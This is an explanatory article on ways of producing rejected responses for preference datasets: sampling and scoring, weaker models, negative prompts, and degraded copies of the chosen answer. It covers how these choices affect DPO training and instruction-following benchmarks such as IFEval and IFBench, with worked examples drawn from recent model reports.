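# Rejected responses in preference datasets: writing them from scratch or deriving them from the chosen response, and the effect on instruction-following

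## What does a preference pair teach, and where can its rejected response come from?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses. The response marked as better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response, or the negative. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and developers hope the model will apply what it learns to other prompts.

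*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the original procedure, in which a model answers each prompt twice, people say which answer they prefer, and the other answer becomes the rejected response. Language models now write and grade much of this data, so whoever builds a dataset can choose how the rejected response is made. A model can write it from the prompt alone, or it can start from the chosen response and make it worse. The two methods produce pairs that look quite different, and it is reasonable to suspect that a model learns different things from them.

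### One prompt with three possible rejected responses

An example prompt is "How should I keep fresh basil? Answer in exactly three bullet points and do not use any commas." *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes both constraints in its list of requirements that a short program can check. A good response and three candidates for the rejected one are below.

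| Response | Text | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | • Trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water. • Cover the leaves loosely with a plastic bag. • Leave the glass on the counter because cold air blackens the leaves. | None |
| Independent weak answer | Basil is a popular herb, and there are many ways to keep it fresh. You can put it in the fridge, in water, or in the freezer. | No bullet points, three commas, vague and partly bad advice |
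| Edited copy | • Trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water. • Cover the leaves loosely, using a plastic bag. • Leave the glass on the counter because cold air blackens the leaves. | One comma |
| Good answer to a different prompt | • Put the leaves in an airtight jar. • Keep the jar in a dark cupboard away from the stove. • Replace the leaves after about a year. | It is about dried basil |

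The independent weak answer differs from the chosen response in layout, punctuation, length, detail and accuracy. A model trained on many such pairs could learn a good deal about general quality, but no single pair isolates the effect of the comma. If the weak answers also tend to be shorter, "prefer the longer answer" fits the labels about as well as "follow the constraints", and the model may learn the wrong rule.

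The edited copy is a near miss, a response that is good except for one identifiable fault, so the comma is the only plausible reason for its label. However, the pair carries no information about whether advice on basil is any good. Planted errors may also differ from the ones the model makes by itself, in which case the model could learn to avoid signs of editing and go on making its own mistakes.

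The dried-basil answer meets both constraints and would be a good reply to a different question. Its problem is visible only when you compare it with the prompt, so pairs like this one could train a model to read the prompt closely. They wouldn't teach it to avoid commas, since both responses already do.

### From a comparison to a training loss

These are guesses about what a model could learn. What it does learn depends on the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score and derives from the scores a probability that one response beats the other:

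$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for "win"), $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "lose"), and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The score $r(x,y)$ is a single number for response $y$ to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

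One way to use the formula is to train a separate network, a reward model, that outputs $r(x,y)$. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

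Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same penalised objective and show that the score it implies is recoverable from the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss. It is shortest when written with the log-ratio of each response, which is $\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ for the chosen one and $\rho_l$, defined in the same way, for the rejected one:

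$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger value keeps the two models closer together. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check actions in graphical interfaces, states that in standard DPO this sum runs from the first response token to the end marker and excludes the prompt.

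A small calculation makes the loss less abstract. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio of the chosen response is +2, which means that the model now gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. Suppose the log-ratio of the rejected response is −3, about a twentieth of its reference probability. Then:

- the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5;
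- the preference probability is σ(0.5), about 0.62;
- the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47.

When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the preference probability is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, but both pushes act on the same parameters, and one can outweigh the other. The step is scaled by a weight that is larger the worse the model orders the pair. In the example the weight is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, and a pair in the wrong order gets a weight above 0.5. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response had become less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

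The formula has no term for where $y_l$ came from. The comma copy and the vague paragraph about herbs both enter it as strings of tokens, each with a probability. The origin of a rejected response can therefore affect training only through the text itself. What matters is how much of the text matches the chosen response, how likely the model already was to write it, and whether it is worse.

### Where the rejected response comes from

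In from-scratch generation, the generator produces the rejected response without access to the chosen one:

$$y_l \sim p(y \mid x) \quad \text{or} \quad y_l \sim p(y \mid x, n)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "sampled from", and $p$ is the generator, which may be the model in training or some other model. The optional $n$ is a negative prompt, an instruction to answer badly. In conditioned generation the chosen response is part of the generator's input, next to an editing instruction $e$ such as "break one of the constraints":

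$$y_l \sim p(y \mid x, y_w, e)$$

Degradation is the procedure in which the instruction is to make a good response worse. Formally, it differs from writing from scratch only in that the rejected response is conditioned on the chosen response $y_w$.

In the most common from-scratch recipe, as *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes it, the model in training writes several responses to a prompt, often five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest becomes the rejected one. This recipe uses no negative prompt, but *Just Say What You Want* (2024) does use one. It adds a prefix requesting an answer worth a given score out of ten, with a lower score for the rejected response. The two responses in a from-scratch pair can also have different authors. In the dataset of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the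 chosen response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs, while several language models wrote the rejected ones. Such a pair contrasts human with machine prose as well as good responses with bad ones, and a model could learn from either contrast.

The two methods also differ in how strongly the responses in a pair depend on each other. Responses written from scratch have little in common beyond the prompt, apart from whatever selection adds, while an edited copy depends on its original almost word for word. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) work out which model minimises the DPO loss, assuming for simplicity that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. That assumption is a fair approximation for from-scratch pairs but false when the rejected response is a degraded copy of the chosen one.

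Two further methods do not fit neatly into either category. One is revision, the reverse of degradation: a model writes a flawed response, and the same model or a stronger one repairs it to produce the chosen response. The two responses are about as similar as those in a degraded pair, but the rejected one is written from scratch and contains mistakes the model made unprompted. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several such systems, including one in which a teacher model corrects a student's answers. Its overview of data for constraint following also covers sampling with a pass-or-fail check and changes to the instruction, but not degradation.

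The other method, which produced the dried-basil answer, is to change the instruction. The generator receives an altered prompt $x'$ and answers it properly, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original $x$. The builder doesn't use the chosen response, but can control the fault about as tightly as by editing it.

However, if the altered prompt changes "exactly three bullet points" to "at least three", some good answers to it will also satisfy the original. Marking one of them as rejected would create label noise, a pair in which the rejected response is as good as the chosen one. Li and colleagues handle this by sorting altered prompts by whether their set of acceptable answers contains the original set, partly overlaps it or doesn't overlap it at all. They then have a language model write a checking program for every constraint, and they keep a program only if it runs and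 gets more than 80% of six test cases right.

A variant in *EvoLM* (2026) is even harder to classify. A model reads an existing response, guesses which question it was meant to answer, and then answers the guessed question to produce the rejected response. If the existing response is the chosen one, its content shapes the rejected response even though it doesn't appear in the final prompt. The dataset in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) instead keeps both responses fixed and varies the stated scenario until the preference between them reverses.

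| Method | What the generator receives | The basil example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | $x$ | Several answers, of which a grader puts the vague paragraph last |
| Negative prompt | $x$ and $n$ | An answer written to deserve three out of ten |
| Degradation | $x$, $y_w$ and $e$ | The chosen response with a comma added |
| Revision | $x$, $y_l$ and $e$; the output is $y_w$ | A model's own answer with a comma, then the same answer without it |
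| Changed prompt | $x'$ | Sound advice on dried basil |

None of these methods sets the size of the quality gap, which is how much better the chosen response is by some stated measure. Researchers have not agreed on the best size. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, favour moderate gaps, while Pan and colleagues find that the quality of the rejected response matters little.

### The benchmarks

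Experiments on rejected responses use a handful of public tests. The most common one for instruction-following, meaning how well a model meets the explicit requirements of a prompt, is IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable instruction, and a program counts how many prompts, or how many individual instructions, a model satisfies. A "loose" score first strips asterisks and opening lines such as "Sure, here it is", because these can make a correct answer fail.

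IFEval has become too easy. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that models with as few as two billion parameters already scored above 80%, and they attribute much of this to overfitting on its 25 types of constraint. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it. A gain on IFEval alone is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions better in general. IFBench is also limited, because its constraints apply to the response as a whole. *LIFT* (2026), a newer benchmark, adds constraints on content and on single parts of a response. Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations of several turns and has 4,501 dialogues in eight languages, according to the survey *Beyond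 Single-Turn* (2025).

There is no such program for chat quality, so the tests rely on a judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. GPT-4 as judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but it was much less reliable when the answers were similar. Given two samples from the same model, it kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when their order changed. A judge may therefore be unreliable at labeling near misses.

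AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's on 805 instructions. Answer length strongly distorts this win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking for detailed instead of concise answers. Their statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

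*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models and judges directly by giving them a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response and counting how often they score the chosen one higher, so guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually has three rejected responses for each chosen one, so guessing yields 25%. Both benchmarks mix several kinds of rejected response. In the 2024 results, the best open model scored 96.9% on ordinary chat, where many pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, and 76.8% on the harder chat section, where many rejected responses answer a slightly different prompt. But it scored 97.3% on the reasoning section, which includes correct code paired with buggy code, so a small difference between two responses does not by itself make a pair hard to rank.

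## How are rejected responses generated from scratch?

A dataset builder can get a rejected response from scratch by having a grader pick a poor answer from several samples, taking an answer from a weaker model, or asking a model to write a bad one. All three methods give the builder little control over what the rejected response gets wrong, which is a drawback when the aim is to teach a model to follow specific instructions.

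### Sampling several responses and rejecting a low scorer

A current example comes from Japan, where Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, document two open models with about 8 and 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on good answers, the team built its preference data in six steps:

1. Draw a prompt, usually at random from the fine-tuning data.
2. Sample four responses from the fine-tuned model.
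3. Have a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, score each response for helpfulness with a whole number from 1 to 10. Prompts about safety get a safety score from 1 to 5 instead.
4. Take the highest scorer as the chosen response and the lowest as the rejected one. If several responses tie for last place, keep up to two of them as rejected responses.
5. Drop the pair unless the top score is above 6 and the two scores differ by at least 2. For safety, the top score must be above 3 and the difference at least 1.
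6. Drop the pair if one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

The minimum top score keeps the best of four poor answers from becoming a chosen response. The minimum difference is meant to remove pairs whose responses the judge can barely tell apart, and the length rule is meant to offset judges' tendency to favour long answers.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Each prompt requires generating and scoring four full responses, even if they all score alike and produce no pair. Longer reasoning before the answer also seems to reduce the number of pairs. One source of maths problems produced 5,000 pairs for the smaller model at the low reasoning setting but only 874 at the high one. Perhaps carefully reasoned solutions tend to earn the same score, although a limit of 64K tokens per response may also have removed some of the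 longest. The team had to do all this twice because each model was trained on its own responses. The benefit is that the rejected responses contain mistakes the model really makes.

The main risk is label noise. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are equally good, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Before rounding, the highest and lowest scores will differ by at least two points about half the time. Choosing the two extremes selects for the judge's errors as well as for quality, so a two-point gap is weaker evidence of a real difference in quality than it seems. Requiring a gap of at least three points would reduce the rate of such false differences to about 15%, but it would also discard many valid pairs.

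*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a pair. A user wants help spreading a damaging claim about somebody, and both sampled replies go along with it. The scoring model, LLaMA-7B, still gave the second reply a 0.577 probability of being better. That was fairly confident for this model, whose preference was weaker in about 60% of pairs. A judge like gpt-oss-120b should do much better than a small model from 2023.

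### Taking the rejected response from a weaker model

Dataset builders can label responses without a grader, according to the model and prompt that produced them. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model this way for their ALMoST system, described in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. They assumed that larger models write better answers, and that more and better example conversations in the prompt also help. So they ranked five set-ups of the LLaMA model, from the 30-billion-parameter version with three carefully written examples down to the 7-billion version with one standard example. All five answered the same 10,000 or so synthetic questions, and in any pair of answers, the one from the lower-ranked set-up became the rejected response.

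The researchers concede that these assumptions "are often wrong", and they filtered the pairs twice. The first filter removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know". It also required the chosen response to be longer than the rejected one, or not much shorter than the average answer to that question. For the second filter, they trained another reward model on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and kept only the pairs in which that model scored the chosen response higher. About 13,000 pairs remained.

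Filtering made the reward model much more accurate. On a set of human comparisons, the final model scored the answer people preferred higher 65.2% of the time. Without the first filter, it did so only 55.5% of the time, less than the 59.4% achieved by always picking the longer answer. Kim and colleagues also found that model size did not reliably predict response quality when the prompts differed. The 7-billion-parameter model with carefully written examples beat a fixed opponent in 52 of 160 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter model with standard examples won 39.

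Recent open recipes use fewer models, with a much larger difference in size between them. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a report on a 3-billion-parameter model, describes preference pairs for the model's reasoning mode in which Qwen3-32B generated the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, whereas the largest model in ALMoST had about four times as many as the smallest. With this larger gap, the label should be wrong less often. The procedure also takes little compute, since each prompt needs only one response from each model and no judge, and the smaller model needs very little compute to run.

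*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, explains why developers might want poor responses. Fine-tuning the model further to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse. The developers then used the same Qwen3-32B responses as the chosen half of preference pairs, with much weaker responses as the rejected half, and the contrast gave a useful training signal. They call this delta learning because it relies on the difference between the two responses, not on the quality of either.

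The pairs do not work equally well in every training setup. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's preference data for DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The first attempt lowered the model's benchmark accuracy, which the developers had not seen when they used the same recipe on an ordinary model. After they switched off two mechanisms that balance the load between the parts, DPO improved the model's helpfulness. The pairs stayed the same, so the training settings probably caused the earlier drop.

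### Asking for a bad answer

A single model can write both responses if the prompts differ. In reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, a method from Yang and colleagues, the builder makes two copies of a prompt, one describing the coming reply as a "harmless response" and the other as a "harmful response". The model continues both, and the reply to the first copy automatically becomes the chosen response while the other becomes the rejected one.

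Each preference pair requires generating two responses but no scoring. The team wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. To sharpen the contrast, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so they labeled previous replies unhelpful when prompting for a helpful one.

They recommend keeping the two copies as similar as possible, even if this reduces the contrast, because any other difference between the prompts could make the responses differ in ways unrelated to harm or helpfulness. One of their prompts for story outlines shows how much the wording can affect the response. It makes the model begin by saying that the premise is difficult and that it will outline a slightly different topic. The rejected outline may then be perfectly good but for a different story, much like the dried-basil answer.

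The team tested the automatic labels by keeping the responses and having a model score them again. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote and scored the responses, GPT-4 preferred the system trained on the automatic labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With a 30-billion-parameter model, that advantage largely disappeared, and the range fell to 36% to 55%. Automatic labels seem to help most when the grader is weak, and far better graders than either of these models are now available.

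The automatic labels were not especially accurate either. A small model trained on them to predict which of two responses people prefer agreed with human judgments of harmlessness only 52.4% of the time when the data came from the 7-billion-parameter model. The corresponding model trained on scored samples agreed 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The procedure does not check that the second response is worse. Yang and colleagues used base models, which had not yet been trained to be helpful and tend to continue a text in whatever manner it suggests. A modern chat model might answer a negative prompt well, or write something so bad that a model would learn very little from the pair. *Just Say What You Want* also depends on the model producing the quality specified in its score-based prompts.

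### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Two independent answers to an open question usually differ in content. Asked how to store fresh basil, a model might recommend a glass of water in one sample and a damp towel in the next. If the towel answer scores lower because it is curt, training also makes the towel advice less likely, even though the advice is fine. Over thousands of prompts, these unintended effects should partly cancel out, because the chosen response will sometimes recommend towels.

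Habits of style are a bigger problem if one author always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much such habits give away. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the stronger model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share for the weaker model, and suppose that $p_c$ is the larger. Someone who cannot judge quality could guess that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both responses or neither have them. If the two models write independently, this guess is right with probability

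$$\text{Acc} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has bullet points, and the bracket covers pairs decided by a coin toss. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the same two models generate every new pair.

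Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose these percentages hold for maths questions but are swapped between the two models in casual chat. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use bullet points 55% of the time overall, so the feature looks harmless. But a model in training can easily distinguish maths questions from chat, and the guess is still right 75% of the time within each domain.

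Curci and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They took a preference dataset with judge-ranked responses from many models and regenerated all the responses using only two models at a time. The larger model in each pair always wrote the chosen response. They then trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on the original dataset and on the two-model versions. Before this training, it scored 61.6% on IFEval. The original dataset raised that score by 7.8 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.3 points on average. Across four benchmarks, the original dataset raised scores by an average of 4.8 points, and the two-model datasets lowered them by 0.1.

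This comparison changes two things at once, because the original dataset used both more models to write responses and a judge. A further experiment used more response-writing models without a judge and recovered part of the difference for most of the models trained, so variety among the response-writing models seems to be part of the explanation. Length alone probably does not explain the difference, because the researchers used a form of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length. However, adding more response-writing models will not stop length from predicting the label if stronger models generally write longer answers.

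These results are hard to reconcile with the recipes built on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 improved in maths, coding, chat and instruction-following after the preference stage. But SmolLM3 was also trained on an existing preference dataset for its non-reasoning mode, and Hugging Face does not compare the two-model pairs with reasoning pairs from a wider range of models. Both accounts could be true if the two-model pairs helped but more varied pairs would have helped more.

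When both responses are sampled from one model, authorship no longer distinguishes them, but the grader can introduce other cues that are difficult to eliminate. For example, the length rule in LLM-jp-4 limits how much longer one response may be, but not which one is longer. If the judge nearly always preferred the longer answer, every surviving pair could have a chosen response 30% longer than the rejected one, and a preference for longer responses would still fit the labels. ALMoST's first filter favors length more directly, since it keeps every pair in which the chosen response is longer and drops some in which it is shorter.

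The method with paired descriptions, which also has one author for both responses, produced a shortcut too. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, the trained system soon began most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because these openings earned a higher reward, so Yang and colleagues removed many of the references to politeness. In another version, whose descriptions covered only harmlessness, the system often gave replies that were harmless but irrelevant to the conversation.

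### When the rejected response obeys the instruction

The basil prompt requires three bullet points and no commas. A competent model will meet both requirements in many of its samples, including the lowest-scoring ones. A weaker model will sometimes meet them too, because three short bullet points aren't hard to write. Even a model prompted for an "unhelpful response" could give useless advice in the correct format, because that instruction doesn't require it to break the comma rule.

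To illustrate the effect on a dataset, suppose that the chosen responses obey the constraints 90% of the time, the rejected ones obey them 60% of the time, and the two are independent.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs | Lesson about the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Breaks them | 36% | Obey them |
| Obeys | Obeys | 54% | None |
| Breaks them | Breaks them | 4% | None |
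| Breaks them | Obeys | 6% | Ignore them |

In more than half of the pairs, both responses follow the instruction or both break it, though the model can still learn something about detail, accuracy or tone from them. In the last row, the model learns the wrong lesson because the chosen response breaks the instruction and the rejected one follows it. A judge may well prefer a detailed, useful answer with two commas to a thin answer with none, and training on that pair rewards the model for putting detail ahead of the user's explicit request.

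The formula for bullet points also applies when the feature is whether a response follows the constraints. With rates of 90% and 60%, the rule "prefer the response that follows the constraints" predicts the label correctly in 65% of pairs, while the stylistic habit in the earlier example did so in 75%. A model that learned only the style would fit such a dataset better than one that learned only to follow the constraints.

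The result is worse still if both responses come from one model and the grader ignores the constraints. If 80% of all samples obey them, only the chosen response obeys in 16% of pairs and only the rejected response obeys in another 16%, so on average the dataset gives no training signal about obedience. The pairs can teach instruction-following only if the score reflects the instruction. Liu and colleagues drew 7,500 of the smaller model's pairs from a collection of instruction-following prompts, and the judge scored these responses with the general helpfulness rubric, which covers usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Under that rubric, a forbidden comma might count as a fault in correctness, or a creative and specific answer might make up for it.

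If a program can check each constraint, it can solve this problem. The builder samples until one response passes and another fails, which takes many more samples when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The two responses will still differ in other ways, but the chosen one will always meet a constraint that the rejected one fails.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used different methods for different kinds of task when training Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. For writing prompts, they sampled responses, scored them with their own reward model and paired them by score. For instruction-following constraints, they constructed and annotated the pairs by hand. They reason that an open-ended writing task rarely has a single best answer, so a model can usefully learn relative quality from ranked samples. With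 constraints, the model has to learn from the pair what the instruction demands, and they report that this worked well for controlling length, for example.

Manual work is expensive, and the dataset, which also covers safety, has more than 100,000 pairs. In the team's own test of just over 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and open-ended answers, and modestly improved instruction-following. The team compared the model before and after training on all the pairs together, so the results don't show whether the model would have learned the constraints as well from sampled pairs.

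## How are rejected responses made from the chosen one?

Degrading the chosen response lets dataset builders control what the rejected response gets wrong. Each pair takes only one extra generation and needs no separate labeling, because the builders know which response was degraded. However, the label is correct only if the degraded response is worse, and a language model told to make a response worse doesn't always do so.

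### From a good response to a stored pair

The dataset builder starts with a good response, such as an expert's answer or the best of several samples. It doesn't have to be perfect, since a copy with one more fault is still worse. But existing mistakes can cause the better response to be labeled as rejected. For example, if the original gives a wrong date and the builder asks for a factual error, the editing model may replace the wrong date with the right one.

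Next, the builder decides which fault to introduce. The fault can come from a general list or be specific to the task. In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), which trains small models to answer questions about images by searching for information, the faults include calling the wrong tool and repeating an earlier search.

The builder then writes the editing instruction. In *SeaPO* (2025), the editing model receives the question, the response, and the name and description of an error. It has to revise the response to clearly contain the error, and output only the revised text. For a near miss, the builder should also tell the model to leave everything else unchanged, because a model that rewrites the whole response may change much more than is needed to add the error.

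After the edit, *SeaPO* uses a second prompt to have a model read the question, the edited answer and the error description, and reply "yes" or "no" to whether the answer contains the error. A "yes" confirms that the error is present but not that the answer is worse, and the check would miss an accidental improvement elsewhere in the text. A more careful builder would also have a judge compare the two responses in both orders, and run a program that lists the words that differ.

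Finally, the builder stores the prompt with the original as the chosen response and the copy as the rejected one. The builder leaves the editing instruction out of the training data, so the model trains on two answers to an ordinary prompt. Recording the fault type with each pair lets the builder find out which faults most often fail the check.

### Four edits to one answer

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape. Use exactly three sentences, include the word 'sunlight' and end with a question." The chosen response meets all three constraints:

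> The Moon makes no light of its own, so we only see the part that sunlight reaches. As the Moon travels around the Earth each month, we see more of that bright half and then less of it. What shape is the Moon tonight?

Each of the four edits below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Edit | What changes | What could confirm the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The first sentence becomes two: "The Moon makes no light of its own. We only see the part that sunlight reaches." | A program that counts sentences |
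| Factual | The second sentence begins "As the Earth's shadow moves across the Moon each month" | A judge that knows the astronomy |
| Omission | The second sentence begins "Over a month" and no longer mentions the Moon's orbit | A judge, though less reliably |
| Tone | The answer begins "As you should know by now" | A judge, but only as a matter of opinion |

The format edit clearly breaks the prompt's limit of three sentences, because the copy has four. A judge asked for its overall preference might still choose the copy, since short sentences suit a ten-year-old. If the builder kept only the pairs on which the judge agreed with the label, this pair would be discarded, even though it is a very clear example of the constraint. Without the three-sentence limit, the copy would be a good answer. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) calls such cases boundary failures.

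The factual edit meets all three constraints, so a program that checks only those would pass both responses. The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, but many people believe it also causes the phases, so a real model could plausibly make this mistake. A competent judge should catch the error, especially when shown the original response alongside it.

The omission is harder to judge because a program can confirm that words were removed, but not that they mattered. Here they did, because the prompt is about why the Moon seems to change shape, and the orbit is the reason. Removing "of its own" instead would have left the answer just as good.

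Most people would find the tone edit patronizing, but some might hardly notice it. For faults like this, the builder could ask several people or judges and keep only the pairs they agree on.

### Slight flaws and obvious ones

Builders also have to decide how bad to make the copy, and two recipes from 2025 take opposite approaches. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (Corbeil, Dada and colleagues, 2025) describes MediPhi, a family of 3.8-billion-parameter clinical models from Microsoft. For the models' final training stages, GPT-4o wrote instructions for tasks such as summarizing a clinical note, and several example inputs and outputs for each instruction. For the preference stage, the team selected about 85,000 highly rated instructions and took up to three input-output pairs from each, which left 130,852 good outputs after filtering.

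GPT-4o then produced the rejected responses. The prompt gives it the role of an expert in subtle flaws and supplies the instruction, the input, the good output and a set of error definitions. For each pair, the team drew one error type at random from a list of twelve:

- ambiguity, partial correctness, misinterpretation and factual inaccuracy;
- logical flaws and simplistic reasoning;
- over-verbosity, brevity, unbalanced detail and stylistic issues;
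- grammatical errors and spelling errors.

GPT-4o had to introduce an error of a randomly drawn type while keeping the output only "marginally worse" and reasonable at first glance. Drawing the type at random prevents GPT-4o from using the same easy fault every time, but it ignores the task. Some tasks are multiple-choice questions, and a one-letter answer could hardly become slightly too brief or contain unbalanced detail.

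Corbeil and colleagues describe no check that the edited outputs were worse. They used GPT-4o mini as a judge earlier on, but it rated the instructions, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that the chosen output is correct either.

DPO made little difference. On CLUE+, a collection of twelve clinical datasets, MediPhi averaged 43.0 after fine-tuning on good answers and 43.4 after DPO, a change that could easily be chance. Phi-3.5 mini, the model from which the team built MediPhi, went through the same two stages, and its average stayed at 42.2 after DPO. Corbeil and colleagues don't compare these pairs with any other kind, so the reason is unclear. The flaws in the rejected responses may have been too slight to teach much, or fine-tuning may already have taught the models most of what the datasets measure.

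*Apertus* (2025), a report on open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, contains a much harsher recipe. Qwen3-32B degrades a good answer over several rounds. In each round it receives the user's prompt, the latest version of the answer and the history of earlier changes. It picks one kind of fault that it has not yet used, explains the choice and rewrites the answer with that fault added. The eleven options are:

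- wrong facts, faulty reasoning, contradictory arguments and misplaced certainty;
- missing parts, irrelevant material, poor organization and bad language;
- ignored format instructions, other skipped instructions, and a wrong or missing final answer.

All earlier faults must stay in the text, and each new one must be significant and "hard to miss". Qwen3-32B must not mark its changes or warn the user about them. For the Moon answer, it might wrongly give the Earth's shadow as the cause in the first round, add spelling mistakes in the second, and cut the closing question off halfway in the third.

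The Apertus team used the degraded answers to test a judge, although the prompt describes its purpose as creating training data. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored answers to questions on controversial topics from 1 to 9 according to how well they followed a charter of Swiss values. To evaluate the scores, the team needed answers whose correct order it already knew, which it could get by counting the rounds of degradation. Comparing two answers directly worked slightly better than scoring each one separately, but to save computation, the team scored every answer first and then compared only the top five in pairs.

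The test gives better evidence that the judge can detect deliberately added faults than that it interprets the charter correctly, because most of the faults concern general quality, whereas the charter covers matters such as personal autonomy and collective decision-making. Qwen3-32B also graded the results after adding the faults itself, so they may have been unusually easy for it to detect.

For ordinary prompts, the Apertus team built training pairs by sampling ten answers from Apertus and others from five other models, then scoring them with a reward model. The chosen response in each pair scored higher than all ten of Apertus's own answers, and the rejected one scored below the 20th percentile of those ten. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a successor that also uses answers from a pool of models, scored by a judge. Neither model provides evidence about the effects of training on degraded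 responses.

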